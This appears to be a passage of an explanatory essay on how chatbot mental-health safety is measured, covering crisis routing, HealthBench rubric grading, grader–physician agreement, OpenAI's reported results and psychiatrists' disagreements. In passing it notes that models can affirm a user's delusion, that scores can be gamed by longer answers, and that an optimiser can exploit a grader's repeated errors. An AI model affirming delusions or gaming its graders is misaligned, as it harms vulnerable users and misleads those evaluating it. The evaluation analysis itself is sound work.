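Clinicians could improve the estimate by reviewing a random sample of flagged users. If they confirmed 300 of 500, about 336,000 of the 560,000 flagged users would be real cases, give or take 24,000. Missed cases are harder to find, because even 160,000 of them would be only one in 5,000 unflagged users.

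### Acting on a possible warning sign

A detector can help protect people in crisis even if it gives a poor estimate of how many there are. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system in ChatGPT that sends sensitive messages to a model better suited to them. The system decides message by message, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). A false alarm usually just makes the answer more cautious, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms.

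A harmless-looking message can be a warning sign if the user said something worrying an hour or a week earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short notes about serious risks, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long to use it.

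In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe answers "improved by 50%" for suicide and self-harm. This could mean a relative increase, such as from 40% to 60%, or a rise of 50 percentage points, such as from 40% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, which is a concern because a mistaken note could affect several later conversations.

### Grading answers with a rubric

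Clinicians can't read every answer from every new version of a model. In rubric grading, experts write a list of criteria for each conversation, and a language model checks whether an answer meets them. The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible.

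Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer gains 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose.

Here is an invented rubric for a user who believes that the neighbours are controlling their thoughts:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
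| Recommends prompt contact with a mental-health professional | +7 |
| Acknowledges the user's fear | +5 |
| Asks whether the user is safe now | +3 |
| Agrees that the neighbours are controlling the user's thoughts | −8 |

An answer that meets all four criteria scores (15 − 8) ÷ 15 = 47%, while one that only acknowledges the user's fear scores 5 ÷ 15 = 33%. The first answer ranks higher even though it confirms the delusion. A separate pass-or-fail check would prevent this, and OpenAI's main safety tests are pass-or-fail checks of whether an answer breaks the company's policy.

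Long answers also have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI now deducts 2.99 percentage points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Without this adjustment, developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer.

### How well automated graders agree with physicians

Physicians judge that an answer meets the criterion in 77% of HealthBench grades, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses macro-F1, which scores the grader separately on "met" and "not met" and averages the two scores. That grader would score 0.87 on "met" and 0 on "not met", for a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

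OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for its grader, GPT-4.1. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples, the grader scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reported a less favourable result on 52 of the original English cases. Its graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, while physicians scored 0.728 against each other. With so few cases, chance may explain some of the difference.

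Newer graders may do better. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, reports that its grader scored an average of 0.826 against two groups of physicians. It used different cases and criteria, so the higher score doesn't prove that its grader is better than GPT-4.1.

Several studies have tested automated graders on mental-health conversations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), agreement was 0.76 when the raters included an automated grader, only 0.01 lower than among the clinicians alone. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a grader appeared biased in opposite directions depending on which of two human experts the researchers compared it with.

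*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested language models as graders of answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. A single model did slightly better than a panel of models. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but the study left the use of expert raters to future work, so the graders may agree less well with clinicians than with the study's raters.

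A good automated grader seems to agree with a physician about as well as another physician would. This is enough to compare versions of a model on thousands of answers, but one physician's opinion is a weak standard for a dangerous case. Using the grader in training is also risky because it may make the same mistake every time, whereas several physicians will make different ones, and an optimiser can learn to exploit a repeated mistake.

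### What OpenAI's results show

OpenAI compared the October 2025 update with the August version of GPT-5 in real traffic and on automated tests. It also had clinicians compare the update with the older GPT-4o, and they reviewed more than 1,800 answers.

| Problem | Fall in undesired answers, real traffic | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians' ratings | Answers that passed automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
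| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI built the automated tests for psychosis and emotional reliance, which produced the most impressive-looking results, around cases that its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Tests chosen this way can exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose two models are equally safe overall, each failing in 10% of difficult conversations, but in different ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 100%.

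The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because they don't depend on an automated grader. All three falls are large for samples of 507 to 677, but OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so a 39% fall could be from 50% to about 30% or from 5% to about 3%.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers, but some of this agreement would happen by chance. If each clinician called a random 70% of answers desirable, two of them would agree 58% of the time.

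Random mistakes by raters would make an improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose undesired answers really fell from 40% to 20%, and each clinician misjudged 15% of answers. Two clinicians would then agree about 75% of the time, and their ratings would show a fall from 43% to 29%, a reduction of a third instead of a half. If the clinicians disagreed because they wanted different things from the chatbot, the measured reduction could not be corrected in this way.

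Later updates have not improved every result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests from August 2026 in which a program plays a distressed user over a long conversation and adapts to the model's replies. In the self-harm tests, the share of replies that broke policy rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying it had seen no such increase in trials with real users. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company did not say how many self-harm conversations those trials included. Such conversations are rare in ordinary use, so a small trial could miss a threefold rise.

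In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported significant gains on conversations where signs of self-harm emerge only gradually. The company later corrected the model's HealthBench scores because it had set up the test wrongly. Outside researchers could catch such errors by repeating the tests, but OpenAI built its mental-health tests for internal use.

### Disagreement that reflects values

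Jafari, Rust and colleagues at Stanford, including Kochenderfer of the ACAS X project, looked more closely at why experts disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities using five-point scales.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. The correlation may be low partly because the answers were similar. If nearly every answer deserves a 4, little of the variation in the ratings can come from real differences.

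The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The abstract puts suicide and self-harm first, but in the detailed results the average deviation was slightly higher for hallucinations (0.602 points) than for suicide (0.598).

The most obvious disagreement was over whether the chatbot had made its limits clear. One psychiatrist wanted it to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Another accepted any answer that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. This second psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2, a difference so consistent that it is very unlikely to be random error.

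In interviews with three psychiatrists, one put avoiding direct harm first, another cared most about whether a person would go on to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these approaches are legitimate but incompatible. The evidence on the question of limits is strong, but three people are too few to show how common each approach is.

The harm ratings are harder to interpret because the paper says that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later treats high harm scores as more harmful. The strictest psychiatrist gave average harm scores above 4.7. If 5 is best, that psychiatrist thought the answers were the least harmful, which is the opposite of the paper's interpretation.

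### Disagreement that better questions can reduce

A much larger study, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), found little sign that some physicians were consistently stricter or more lenient than others. It analysed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but differences in general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades.

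Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was unclear, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was almost the same, 13.4%, where medicine has no settled answer. Adding the missing details to a test conversation should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

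The two studies are compatible because their clinicians answered different kinds of question. HealthBench physicians judged whether an answer met a specific criterion, while the psychiatrists scored broad qualities such as empathy. More specific questions seem to improve agreement. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that a more structured rubric raised a grader's agreement with six experts from 0.431 to 0.787, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

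However, specific criteria don't resolve disagreements about values. All three psychiatrists could agree on whether an answer says "I am an AI" and still disagree about how many points that should earn, and whoever sets the points makes that choice for them.

Neither study asked clinicians to rate the same answer again some weeks later, which would help to separate noise from differences in values. If clinicians contradict themselves as often as they contradict their colleagues, most of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their own ratings but still differ from colleagues, the disagreement probably reflects different standards. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists rereading a type of borderline breast biopsy repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

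### What averaging hides

Developers usually average experts' ratings, which can settle a dispute without anyone noticing. Suppose three psychiatrists rate an answer 4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.3. When the chatbot adds a reminder that it is an AI, the first still gives 4, the second finds the answer colder and gives 3, and the third gives 5. The average rises to 4.0, so a model trained on it will learn to add the reminder every time. The model follows the third psychiatrist's rule because that psychiatrist's scores changed the most. Lepird's pooled answers from pilots and regulators could hide a conflict in the same way.

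Jafari and colleagues recommend publishing how well raters agree, recording each rater's approach alongside the ratings, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review. A crisis line could then choose the approach that suits its callers. Choosing is harder for a general chatbot, because its next user could be curious or in danger.

Sending disputed cases to people also requires predicting which cases experts would dispute. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to do this from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their best model ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For now, sending people every case on a topic such as suicide is more practical than trying to pick out individual disputes.

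### Outside tests and users' outcomes

The outside studies give useful evidence about graders and experts, but none of them repeated OpenAI's comparison of the October update with earlier models. Jafari and colleagues used the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Agnoli and colleagues' September 2026 study tested the AI summaries in Google's search results instead, which earned only 38.2% of the available HealthBench points. Where physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. The summaries' short length, 283 words on average, may partly explain the low total but doesn't excuse the harmful claims.

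All these results concern what a chatbot wrote. OpenAI's figures do not show whether users sought help, recovered or harmed themselves afterwards, and the outside studies did not follow users either. One of the psychiatrists pointed out that a reassuring answer might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

A randomised study could give consenting users different versions of the chatbot and ask them several weeks later whether they had contacted a professional. The study would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share who had done so. The people in most danger might be the least likely to take part or answer later, so researchers would need another way to find out what happened to them.
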